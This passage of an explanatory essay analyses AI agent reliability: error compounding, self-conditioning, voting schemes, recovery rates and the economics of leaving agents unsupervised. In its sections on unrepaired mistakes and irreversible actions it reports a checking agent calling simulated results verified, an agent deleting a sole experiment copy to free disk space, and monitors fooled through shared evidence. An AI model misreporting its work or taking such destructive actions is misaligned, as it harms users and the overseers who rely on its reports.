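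OpenAI has published success rates for the research tasks its staff hand to coding agents, which provide another test of the formula. According to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. If the hazard is constant, doubling the length should square the success rate, which would give 21%. The Weibull with *k* = 0.6 gives 31%, which is closer. The March figures, 23% and 13%, show the same pattern, with squaring predicting 5% and the Weibull 11%. This is weaker evidence than a benchmark, because staff decide what to delegate and may pass on only those long tasks that suit an agent. OpenAI also warns that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved.

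Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to dispute the horizon trend itself. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and he blames benchmarks built from tidy tasks that a program can grade. METR partly agrees, saying that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do substantially worse when it grades their output as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

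### What happens inside one run

METR's curve compares different tasks. Testing whether mistakes make further mistakes more likely requires keeping the work the same as the run gets longer. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the total without writing out any working.

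The study tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation grew, even by the lenient measure, which doesn't count an earlier wrong total against the model.

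Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for why models become less accurate over long conversations. Length itself might confuse models, or models might match the quality of their own earlier answers. The researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect on the same history. When the history contained more errors, accuracy fell further in models of every size. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

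Reasoning models in the Qwen3 family showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering, which may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a plausible continuation. Or the models may start each turn fresh, because their notes from earlier turns are absent and they don't look back at their previous totals. Sinha and colleagues got a similar improvement from a model without reasoning by showing it only the most recent turns.

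Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. At 80% accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up lists of no more than six words without writing out their steps. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got past 100 words, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Under the constant-error formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 9,750 additions.

Self-conditioning weakens the *pⁿ* argument less than it first appears to. The formula counts a run as lost at the first mistake, so later mistakes can't lower the success rate further. Qwen3-32B lost half its runs by turn 15 because its first mistakes came early, and later ones did not affect that score. Self-conditioning matters in jobs where mistakes can be repaired, because a model that imitates its own mistakes is less likely to repair them.

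Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect outside their artificial task, in annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct is subjective. An agent may also keep repeating a failed search because it cannot find a better approach, rather than because it is imitating its past errors.

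### Does the hazard rise during a run?

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four kinds of task in 10,664 runs. Three kinds are streams of small operations, such as keeping account balances up to date. In the fourth, the agent follows a hidden chain by calling a tool that reveals one link at a time. A constant-error curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal still concludes that degradation accelerates within a run, because average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third.

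That drop is weaker evidence of a rising hazard than it looks, because the hazard rate covers only runs that have not yet gone wrong, while Mittal's average includes those that have. Mittal reports that the first error tends to come about a third of the way through and that agents rarely recover from it. If so, more runs have already gone wrong in the last third than in the first, and average accuracy would fall even with a constant hazard.

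The chain-following task offers better evidence. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of the chain in every run at four links, in 87% of runs at eight and in 13% at sixteen. Under the formula, the success rate at sixteen links should be the square of the rate at eight, which is 76% for this model. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% at eight links to zero at sixteen, and DeepSeek-V3 from 67% to 27%, where the formula gives 45% for both. Only the length of the task changes, so for these models each link seems to have become riskier as the chain grew. The samples are small, since every success rate Mittal prints for this task is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs for each combination. Oddly, Qwen2.5-7B did better at sixteen links than at four.

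Mittal's forecasts for longer work don't follow from the formula behind them. With an average per-step accuracy of 0.61, Mittal projects 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100. But 0.61 to the power 8 is about 2%, and to the power 100 it is almost zero. The projections may come from averaging over models and tasks of very different reliability, including some whose success rates hardly decline with length, but then no single per-step accuracy determines them.

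Shortening a model's context helped in Sinha and colleagues' experiment but made success fall faster in Mittal's. The difference may come from the tasks. In the running-sum task, the last total holds everything the model needs, while Mittal suggests that agents in the other tasks lose track once earlier reasoning disappears. Nearly all the declines in both studies come from models that were not reasoning before they answered, so neither shows how the leading agents of late 2026 behave over a long run.

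### Testing a claim of faster-than-formula decay

Khanal and colleagues make the strongest claim on this side, that reliability decays "super-linearly", meaning faster than *pⁿ*. They completed 23,392 runs with ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Average success was 76% on short tasks, 60% on medium, 51% on long and 52% on very long ones.

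The test treats a medium task as twice as long as a short one and a long task as four times as long, so the formula predicts the short-task success rate squared for medium tasks and raised to the fourth power for long ones. Two examples fall below the prediction. Qwen3 30B scored 22% on long tasks, where the formula gives 33%, and Mistral Nemo scored 12% on medium tasks, where it gives 29%.

The paper's other results are less favourable to the claim. On medium tasks, five or six of the ten models fall below the formula, depending on which of the paper's two slightly different tables one uses, and some only barely. On long tasks only two do, and Mistral Nemo itself beats the prediction, succeeding 12% of the time against a predicted 8%. If very long tasks are counted as eight times as long as short ones, all ten models beat the formula on them, and average success barely changes between long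 and very long tasks. A falling hazard would produce this pattern, in which success drops quickly and then levels off.

The doubling assumption also favours the claim. Medium tasks take people 5 to 30 minutes and long ones 30 to 120, so the real multiples are probably larger than two and four. Larger multiples would lower the formula's predictions, so more models would beat them.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed acceleration to correlated errors, since an agent that forms a wrong idea tends to stick with it. They argue that this correlation makes long tasks exponentially harder. But if a task must be completed without mistakes and the average error rate at each step stays the same, correlation makes success more likely, because it concentrates the mistakes in fewer runs. Suppose each of two steps fails 10% of the time. Then 81% of runs are free of mistakes if the failures are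 independent, and 90% are if the failures always occur together.

They also report that GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones before completing the first subtask. They read this as a sign of correlated errors. It fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder from the start, and that much of the extra failure therefore has little to do with errors accumulating.

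Their measure of "meltdown", a collapse into incoherent behaviour, has a related weakness. It flags runs in which an agent's choice of tools becomes more varied, but a competent agent may well use many tools in quick succession, and an agent stuck repeating one call would show less variety. By this measure DeepSeek-V3 melted down in 19% of its very long tasks, more than any other model, yet it completed about 80% of them.

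### The same task eight times

Repeating the same task shows how failures cluster. In 2024, GPT-4o, a model long since superseded, scored 61% on one try at a retail task in τ-bench and 25% on eight in a row. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 61% chance, GPT-4o would succeed eight times in a row only about 2% of the time, since 0.61 to the power 8 is 0.019.

Tasks that differ in difficulty would produce this gap. Suppose that GPT-4o always completed a quarter of the tasks and had a 48% chance on each of the others. It would then complete 61% of tasks on a single try and 25% on all of eight tries. Other mixtures would also produce the gap, including some in which the agent never completes certain tasks.

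METR observed such a mixture when it tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% average success rate therefore describes only some of the tasks.

### Falling across tasks, rising within a run

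Hamilton's falling hazard and Sinha and colleagues' rising error rate are compatible because they are measured against different variables. METR and Hamilton compare tasks by how long they take people, while Sinha and colleagues follow a single conversation from turn to turn. The METR data therefore don't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, although the title of Ord's retraction suggests they do.

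A mixture of easy and hard tasks is enough to make the hazard appear to fall, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote to his 2025 paper. For example, if an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of 16 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones, its overall hazard will appear to fall when it is tested on equal numbers of both.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Constant hazard, projected from the first row |
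|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% | 53% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 8% |
| 16 hours | 50% | about 0% | 25% | 0.6% |

Success across all tasks declines much more slowly than projected, even though the agent never improves during a run. The hard tasks drop out first, so the longer successes come almost entirely from the easy ones. Even if the hazard rose a little within each task, the pooled data could still give a Weibull shape below 1, which indicates a falling hazard.

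Hamilton's interpretation is that agents that survive the early part of a task have overcome its problems, and that people are better at this than models. That may also be true, but METR's success rates can't distinguish this explanation from a mixture of task difficulties, because they show whether a run succeeded, not when it went wrong. Settling the question would require logging the time of the first fatal error in many runs of the same long tasks, using current reasoning models.

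The formula therefore works best for one agent doing one kind of work, with an error rate measured on that work. Applied to an average over many kinds, it underestimates success on long tasks and overestimates it on short ones. Users may also be able to leave an agent unsupervised for longer, even if its accuracy stays the same, by learning which tasks it completes reliably. OpenAI reported that agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring the training of models and 25% when writing code to run and serve them, so a researcher who delegates only the monitoring gets much more reliable work than one who delegates both.

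## Can checking, retrying and voting make up for unreliable steps?

Checking, retrying and voting can make up for quite unreliable steps if mistakes are caught before they do lasting damage. One system made more than a million correct moves in a row this way, although its language model got roughly one move in a thousand wrong. Most agents work under worse conditions, because they often miss their mistakes, or notice them and carry on, and some of their actions can't be undone.

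### Clean, contaminated and failed runs

Unlike the formula *pⁿ*, a model that Wang and colleagues describe leaves room for repair by giving a run three possible states. A run is clean while nothing is wrong, contaminated while it carries an error that the agent could still put right, and failed once the damage is permanent. At each step:

- a clean run picks up an error with probability *q*, the per-step error rate;
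- a contaminated run gets rid of its error with probability *r*, the recovery rate, fails for good with probability *b*, and otherwise stays contaminated;
- a failed run stays failed.

The New York run became contaminated when the agent read "Friday" as Saturday. The agent might have recovered by comparing the search results with the traveller's message. The run failed when the agent paid for a non-refundable seat.

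Wang and colleagues illustrate the model with assumed values of *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05. If the agent never recovers, it has about an 11% chance of getting through 100 steps without failing and a 5% chance (0.97 to the power 100) of being clean at that point. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an outstanding error at each step, these chances rise to 64% and 58%. The first two rows below show their example, and the rest apply the same model to other values.

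| Error rate *q* | Recovery rate *r* | Failure rate *b* | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 5% | 11% | 5% |
| 3% | 25% | 5% | 64% | 58% |
| 3% | 50% | 5% | 77% | 73% |
| 3% | 95% | 5% | 87% | 84% |
| 1.5% | 25% | 5% | 79% | 75% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 5% | 67% | 61% |
| 3% | 25% | 1% | 90% | 81% |

Raising the recovery rate from 0% to 25% helps almost as much as cutting the error rate from 3% to 0.5%. An agent that is 97% accurate and fairly good at fixing its errors can therefore last about as long as one that is 99.5% accurate and never fixes any.

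The reason becomes clearer from the hazard rate. In a long run, the odds that a surviving agent is clean rather than contaminated settle down, and from then on its hazard rate is a constant, *h*. This is the smaller solution of

*h*² − (*q* + *r* + *b*)*h* + *qb* = 0

When recovery is quick, *h* is so small that its square hardly matters, which leaves

*h* ≈ *qb* / (*q* + *r* + *b*)

In the example with 25% recovery, the approximation gives 0.45% per step and the exact value is 0.46%. Without recovery the approximation is poor, giving 1.9% when the exact value is 3%. If errors are also rare compared with repairs, the hazard is close to *q* multiplied by *b*/(*r* + *b*), the share of errors that turn into failures before the agent repairs them. At *r* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.05 that share is one in six, so a 3% error rate causes failures about as often as a 0.5% rate would without repairs.

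Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in their model depends mainly on *r*. This holds over the range they plot, but the benefit of raising *r* shrinks as *r* grows. Doubling *r* from 25% to 50% helps slightly less than halving the error rate. Even an agent with the highest possible recovery rate, 95% when *b* is 5%, would still fail about once in 690 steps. To last longer, it would have to make fewer mistakes, or a smaller share of them would have to be fatal. Halving *q* roughly doubles the horizon at any high recovery rate, so the claim that small gains in accuracy greatly lengthen runs still holds when agents can recover from mistakes.

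### A million moves by vote

Voting repairs a mistake before it enters the run at all. Meyerson and colleagues relied on it in MAKER, their system for the twenty-disk Towers of Hanoi. The model was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each move went through three stages:

1. A program calls the model for a single move. The model sees the rules, the previous move, the current position and a procedure to follow. If the previous move left the smallest disk alone, the procedure is to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it is to make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model returns its move and the resulting position.
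2. The program throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and calls the model again.
3. The program keeps collecting answers until one of them is three votes ahead of every other. The winning position goes into the call for the next move.

The required lead is written *k*. To calculate what it achieves, Meyerson and colleagues assume that each answer is right with probability *p* and that all wrong answers are identical, the worst case for a vote. The contest is then a version of the gambler's ruin, a classic problem about two players who bet until one has won all the other's money. The right answer wins with probability

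1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

At 99% accuracy, a lead of two brings the error rate down from one in 100 to about one in 9,800, and a lead of three brings it to about one in 970,000. Every extra vote divides it by 99. Raising the formula to the power *s* gives the chance of completing *s* steps without a mistake. Solving for *k* gives the smallest lead that reaches a target chance of success, *t*, for the whole task:

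*k* = ln(*t*^(−1/*s*) − 1) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), rounded up

The number of answers needed per step is about *k*/(2*p* − 1) on average. For the million-move puzzle and a 95% target, which is the one Meyerson and colleagues used, the formulas give:

| Accuracy of one answer | Lead needed | Average answers per step | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 2 | 2.0 | 99.0% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 99.9% |
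| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 98.9% |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 97.6% |
| 60% | 42 | 210 | 95.9% |

The required lead, *k*, has to be a whole number, so the system overshoots the target. With a 98% target, a model that is 90% accurate needs a lead of nine and about eleven answers per step, while one that is 99% accurate still needs a lead of four.

Without voting, a model would need an error rate of about one in 20 million for a 95% chance of finishing. With voting, a model with a 10% error rate can do the same job as one with a 1% error rate by making about two and a half times as many calls. Longer tasks need few extra calls per step, because the required vote lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a model that is 99% accurate, a task a million times longer would raise the required lead from four to seven.

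Accuracy is therefore one component of cost, and Meyerson and colleagues chose their model by its projected cost for the whole task. Among the commercial models they compared, o3-mini made the fewest mistakes and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token, but gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest projected cost. They estimate that choosing it saved thousands of dollars. An expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it never made a mistake. The run took at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total, and every move was correct.

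### When voting works

Meyerson and colleagues deliberately included a procedure in the prompt that determines every move, to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's summary of the work, likewise describes MAKER as executing a known plan and names idea generation and planning as the next step. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of code could also solve the puzzle, and say they wanted a test of long execution, not a useful solution.

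In a smaller experiment, the model chose the steps itself. Some calls proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. The system solved every problem it was given with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that voting can also work for choosing a plan, though multiplication has a single right answer and there are well-known ways to break it up.

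Voting also requires a way to tell whether two answers agree. MAKER counts answers as equal only if they match exactly, which is easy for moves but hard for emails. Matching also gets harder when each call covers more work. At 99% accuracy per move, an attempt at a thousand moves would almost never be completely right, and the wrong attempts would rarely match each other, so hardly any answer would take the lead in the vote. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but the judge would make errors too.

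The hardest condition to meet is that errors aren't shared between answers, because voting selects the most common answer, right or wrong. Suppose a model is right on 99.9% of steps. If every step has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of error, voting removes nearly all the mistakes. If the errors instead all come from one kind of step that the model always gets wrong, voting removes none.

MAKER came close to this problem at move 10,241, which took eighteen votes, far more than any other. In the wrong answers printed in the paper, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. Before the full run, the model was tested twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves and got none of them wrong both times. A sample of that size had only about a 1% chance of including any particular move that the model tends to get wrong, so the tests could not rule out a few such moves. In the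 full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce. Discarding long and misformatted answers reduced the number of these moves, and Meyerson and colleagues think this may be critical for longer tasks.

Retrying a whole task has the same limit. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, so retries would probably raise its success rate on such tasks only from a half to about two thirds, even with a perfect checker to reject bad attempts.

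In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann described an early version of this approach. He showed how to build a reliable machine out of parts that sometimes malfunction, by running copies of each operation and passing their results through components that output the majority. He assumed that malfunctions were independent and rare enough. The majority components could malfunction too, so a single vote was never more reliable than the component that took it. MAKER avoids that limit because an ordinary program counts the votes, but the limit applies again if a language model does the checking.

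Checking can catch far fewer errors when the checker sees what the worker saw. If a worker and a checker each miss 10% of errors and miss them independently, 1% get past both. If the checker misses half of the errors that the worker missed, 5% do. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors went through a source of evidence that they shared. At the same level of safety, counting independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best voting rule blocked 7.4%.

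### Mistakes that agents don't repair

Few agents work under MAKER's conditions. Wang and colleagues studied how agents fail in practice by examining 95 failed runs of six systems in which several AI agents work together. Most of the runs involved questions that require web research or calculation. In each run, they looked for the earliest mistake that led to the failure and for any sign of it that an agent could have used.

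The median mistake occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in seven of those runs. In 41, an agent received it but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged. One checking agent, for example, noted that some distances between places were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

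An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by replanning or retrying, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents repeated the same loop in a slightly different form. Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agents would have repeated it.

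The study can't measure the recovery rate *r*, because it includes only failed runs and selects the mistake that led to each failure. A mistake that agents fully repaired would not qualify, so reading these results as a recovery rate would put *r* at zero. Agents did repair some mistakes. In most of the eleven runs where Wang and colleagues located the origin later than an existing human label, the human had marked a real error that the agents later fixed. The finding that agents ignore evidence is more informative, because the selection did not require that evidence to be present.

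The annotation also has limits. An AI model, Claude, read the logs and filled in the records, and Wang and colleagues have no figures on how often human annotators would agree with it. Claude rated its confidence as high for 38 of 96 records. The step it chose as the origin was within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs that had a human label, although the two labels mark slightly different things. Some failures had little to do with agents' judgment. In 26 of the 58 hand-built runs in one of the source collections, the model provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent, and in 25 of these the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

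Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied successful runs as well as failed ones, so their data are more informative about recovery from mistakes. They assembled 2,518 runs of agents that repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that contained one, and agents still solved the task in 30.5% of those runs.

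That average combines very different results. After a first mistake, software agents solved the task 72% of the time and terminal agents 19%. The software agents were no better at spotting their errors, which they overlooked in their reasoning in 76% of cases. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the environment, where a failing test or an error message exposes the mistake and a passing test confirms the repair. Terminal agents usually noticed a mistake but had no comparable way to confirm a fix. However, the two groups did different tasks, and harder tasks would also make recovery less likely, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

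After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software work and 5.3% in terminal work. If 28% of software mistakes and 81% of terminal mistakes are fatal, software agents make a fatal error on roughly 0.8% of steps and terminal agents on roughly 4.3%, about five times as often. The terminal agents' higher error rate accounts for a factor of 1.8 in this difference, and their weaker recovery for a factor of 2.9.

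A correct step may still build on an earlier mistake, as the hotel booking for Saturday night did. Terminal agents followed a wrong step with a correct one 42% of the time. Of the failed software and terminal runs, 84% ended on a step that looked correct.

Agents respond best to obvious errors. When nothing was visibly broken, the agents in Rahman and colleagues' study caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which researchers put faults into the results of agents' tools. Agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials and a plausible but wrong value in 59%. In another benchmark, which placed agents in 2,250 desktop sessions that already contained an error, the rate at which agents noticed the error never exceeded 44%.

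Better checkers could help. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, and the best of them succeeded in 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Scout, on human labels, and it found mistakes more often than the large models. Using Scout to pick the most promising of several finished attempts at a task raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on a terminal benchmark, from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software benchmark, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on the biology tasks, without any change to the agent.

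On the terminal benchmark, Scout chose from five attempts per task. If those attempts had failed independently and Scout had always recognised a good one, success would have been above 99.9%. It reached 90.2% because the agent repeatedly fails some tasks and Scout sometimes chooses badly. Rahman and colleagues still cut the failure rate nearly in half, at about five times the cost of running the agent once. Achieving the same reduction by making the agent itself more accurate might be much harder.

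### Actions that can't be undone

In the three-state model, a run can't go straight from clean to failed, so there is always at least one step in which to catch a mistake. In practice, some mistakes are final as soon as they happen. Suppose that 3% of an agent's steps are wrong and one in ten of those errors is final. Even if the agent repaired every other mistake at once, it would have only a 74% chance of completing 100 steps, and its horizon at 50% success could not exceed about 230 steps.

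Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. A system that chooses among several attempts by whether they passed would have kept this run. AI judges that reviewed all 2,518 runs flagged 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. None was necessary for the task, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. The count is uncertain because the judges disagreed more about safety than about anything else.

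Retrying can also cause harm. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. Conventional software attaches a unique label to each request so that the bank can recognise a duplicate. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes a new request on each attempt, so the second may not match the first. In one benchmark they cite, agents that simply retried after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another, attaching a unique label to every request lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

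Wang and colleagues' 95 runs provide little evidence about this problem, because in 92 of them no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system. Most published recovery rates also come from benchmarks run in sandboxes, which researchers can reset. Agents that handle real money and messages may well recover less often than those rates suggest.

Developers can make some final actions reversible by delaying them. Wang and colleagues describe systems that hold an agent's outgoing messages and transactions until a check passes, so that any earlier mistake can still be undone. A person can also approve the messages and transactions, but this ends the unsupervised stretch. In the model, delay lowers *b* without changing the agent. In the table above, with *r* at 25%, lowering *b* from 5% to 1% raises the chance of getting through 100 steps from 64% to 90%.

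A check is most useful just before an action the agent can't undo. On the New York trip, choosing the ticket is the fifth step. At 99% accuracy per step, there is a 4.9% chance that at least one of the five goes wrong. If the agent compares the ticket with the original message before paying, and this catches nine in ten mistakes, the chance of buying a wrong ticket falls to about 0.5%. Raising the accuracy of all five steps to 99.9% would have about the same effect.

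### When accuracy is the limit, and when recovery is

Per-step accuracy limits an agent least when the agent can easily test and undo its work, as in much programming. Developers can then get longer runs out of the same model by adding tests, votes or extra attempts, and a less accurate model mostly just needs more computing. The claim that unreliable steps are what holds agents back is too strong for this kind of work.

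Where feedback is poor, weak recovery from errors often limits agents more than inaccurate steps do, as seems to have been the case for the terminal agents. A developer could lengthen these agents' runs by giving them better tests or a checker like Scout. More accurate steps would also help, since the rate of fatal errors falls in proportion to *q*.

Retries and votes can't make up for inaccuracy when a step is both irreversible and hard to check, or when a model makes the same mistake consistently. Higher average accuracy won't necessarily help either, because the gain may come entirely from steps where the agent could already repair its mistakes.

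Even where voting works, making the model more accurate still helps, and by more than the basic formula suggests. When the winning answer must lead by three votes, the error rate after voting is roughly the cube of the original rate. Halving the original rate therefore lets an agent complete about eight times as many steps, until shared errors become the main limit. An improvement that developers make for chatbot users could thus help an agent with good checks more than it helps an agent without them.

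## Is unreliability what keeps agents from being deployed without supervision?

Unreliability is one of the main reasons people keep agents under supervision, but making each step more accurate would solve only part of the problem. Some companies could already save money by leaving agents unsupervised on cheap, low-stakes work. Where mistakes are expensive, they would need a success rate so high that almost nobody could confirm it. People who build agents name reliability as their biggest challenge, but they include problems that a more accurate model would not fix, such as gaps in testing and difficulty connecting agents to old software.

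### When it pays to leave an agent alone

Suppose a company can have a person review each finished task before it takes effect. The review costs *c* and catches a share *d* of failures, and a failure that nobody catches costs *L*. If the agent succeeds with probability *P*, review prevents an average loss of (1 − *P*) × *d* × *L* per task. Leaving the agent unattended therefore pays when

(1 − *P*) × *d* × *L* < *c*

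If a review costs $20 and catches 80% of failures, and an undetected failure costs $500, leaving the agent unattended saves money when it succeeds more than 95% of the time. If an undetected failure costs $50,000, the agent has to succeed more than 99.95% of the time. The table converts these success rates into steps, using the formula *pⁿ*.

| Cost of an undetected failure | Success rate needed | Steps allowed at 99.9% per step | Steps allowed at 99.99% per step |
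|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 50% | 693 | 6,931 |
| $500 | 95% | 51 | 512 |
| $5,000 | 99.5% | 5 | 50 |
| $50,000 | 99.95% | none | 5 |

An agent that gets 999 steps in 1,000 right can therefore run for about 51 steps on the $500 task. On the $50,000 task it cannot take even one, because the 0.1% chance of failure on a single step is already too high.

When the required success rate is high, the number of steps allowed is roughly *c* / (*d* × *L* × (1 − *p*)). Halving either the error rate or the damage a failure can do doubles this number. A company can therefore let an agent run unattended for longer without changing the model, for example by capping how much the agent may spend.

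In the example, a review always costs $20, but longer tasks usually take longer to check. If review costs 40 cents per step, both sides of the inequality grow with the number of steps, so task length barely affects the accuracy required. With a $500 loss, unattended work costs less than reviewed work when per-step accuracy is above about 99.9%, whether the task has ten steps or a hundred.

The company can also choose not to use the agent. At the break-even point in the $500 example, it loses an average of $25 per task with or without review. An unattended agent fails one time in twenty at $500 a failure, while a reviewed agent costs $20 for the review and another $5 for the failures the reviewer misses. The average loss at break-even is *c*/*d*, whatever *L* is, so with the same *c* and *d*, a break-even agent that saves less than $25 worth of work per task isn't worth using.

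The company also needs to know *P*. If an agent completes 59 trial tasks without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that its success rate is above 95%. Being equally confident that the rate is above 99.95% requires about 6,000 consecutive successes. Published benchmarks are little help, since even the task length at which agents reach 99% success is very uncertain.

### Ten steps before a person steps in

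*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines how much developers let their agents do, using interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses collected between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 described a system in production or a pilot phase, and 60 of those answered a question about how many steps the agent takes before a person intervenes. Among these 60, 68% said at most ten steps, and 47% said fewer than five.

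*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) takes these limits as a sign that current models lack the reliability for longer autonomous work. A step limit alone can't establish that. Under the rule above, with the same $20 review, a company would stop its agent after ten steps if the agent were about 99.5% accurate per step and a failure cost $500, or if it were 99.995% accurate and a failure cost $50,000. The interviewed teams attributed their limits to complex problems, planning that varies from one run to the next, and the time that extra steps take. Varying plans are unreliability in the narrow sense, but slowness is not.

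In the survey, the largest share of respondents (38%) chose "core technical performance" as their top priority in development, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. That category includes robustness and scalability as well as reliability, so the share who had reliability itself in mind may be smaller.

The interviews clarify what the builders meant. Seven of the 20 teams couldn't test their agent thoroughly and relied on experts to review its work while they built test sets. Five found that mistakes increased as tasks became more complex, especially when the agent had to combine different kinds of data. Five had trouble fitting the agent into older systems with their own security and compliance rules, and had to narrow what it did. Pan and colleagues count all of these as reliability problems, and some teams reported more than one. The mistakes on complex tasks resemble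 the compounding in the formula. However, a team that can't measure its agent's accuracy would have to keep its reviewers even after switching to a much better model, at least until it could demonstrate the improvement.

Most teams also built their agents so that long unsupervised runs couldn't happen. Sixteen of the 20 gave the agent a fixed sequence of tasks. One of these agents, which helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment where automated tests checked the results.

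The sample leaves out teams whose agents never reached users, possibly because of unreliability, so the study could understate the problem. Its participants came largely from events at the University of California, Berkeley and the researchers' professional networks. The models are about a year old, and Pan and colleagues caution against treating the percentages as lasting estimates. They do expect that developers will still choose to have agents stop for a person as models improve.

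### Equal accuracy, unequal review

Review takes less work if the reviewer checks only the doubtful cases. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested how well agents' stated confidence identifies them. Their employer, Scale AI, supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They gave 16 systems the same 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the record, answered "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and gave its confidence as a percentage. A simple policy accepted every answer above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a person.

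The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers)

No clinicians took part. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, so no policy in the study could do better than 90%. They chose each system's threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval cleared the target.

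GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a reviewer and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, where guessing would give 50%. Across all 16 systems, this ability had almost no correlation with accuracy.

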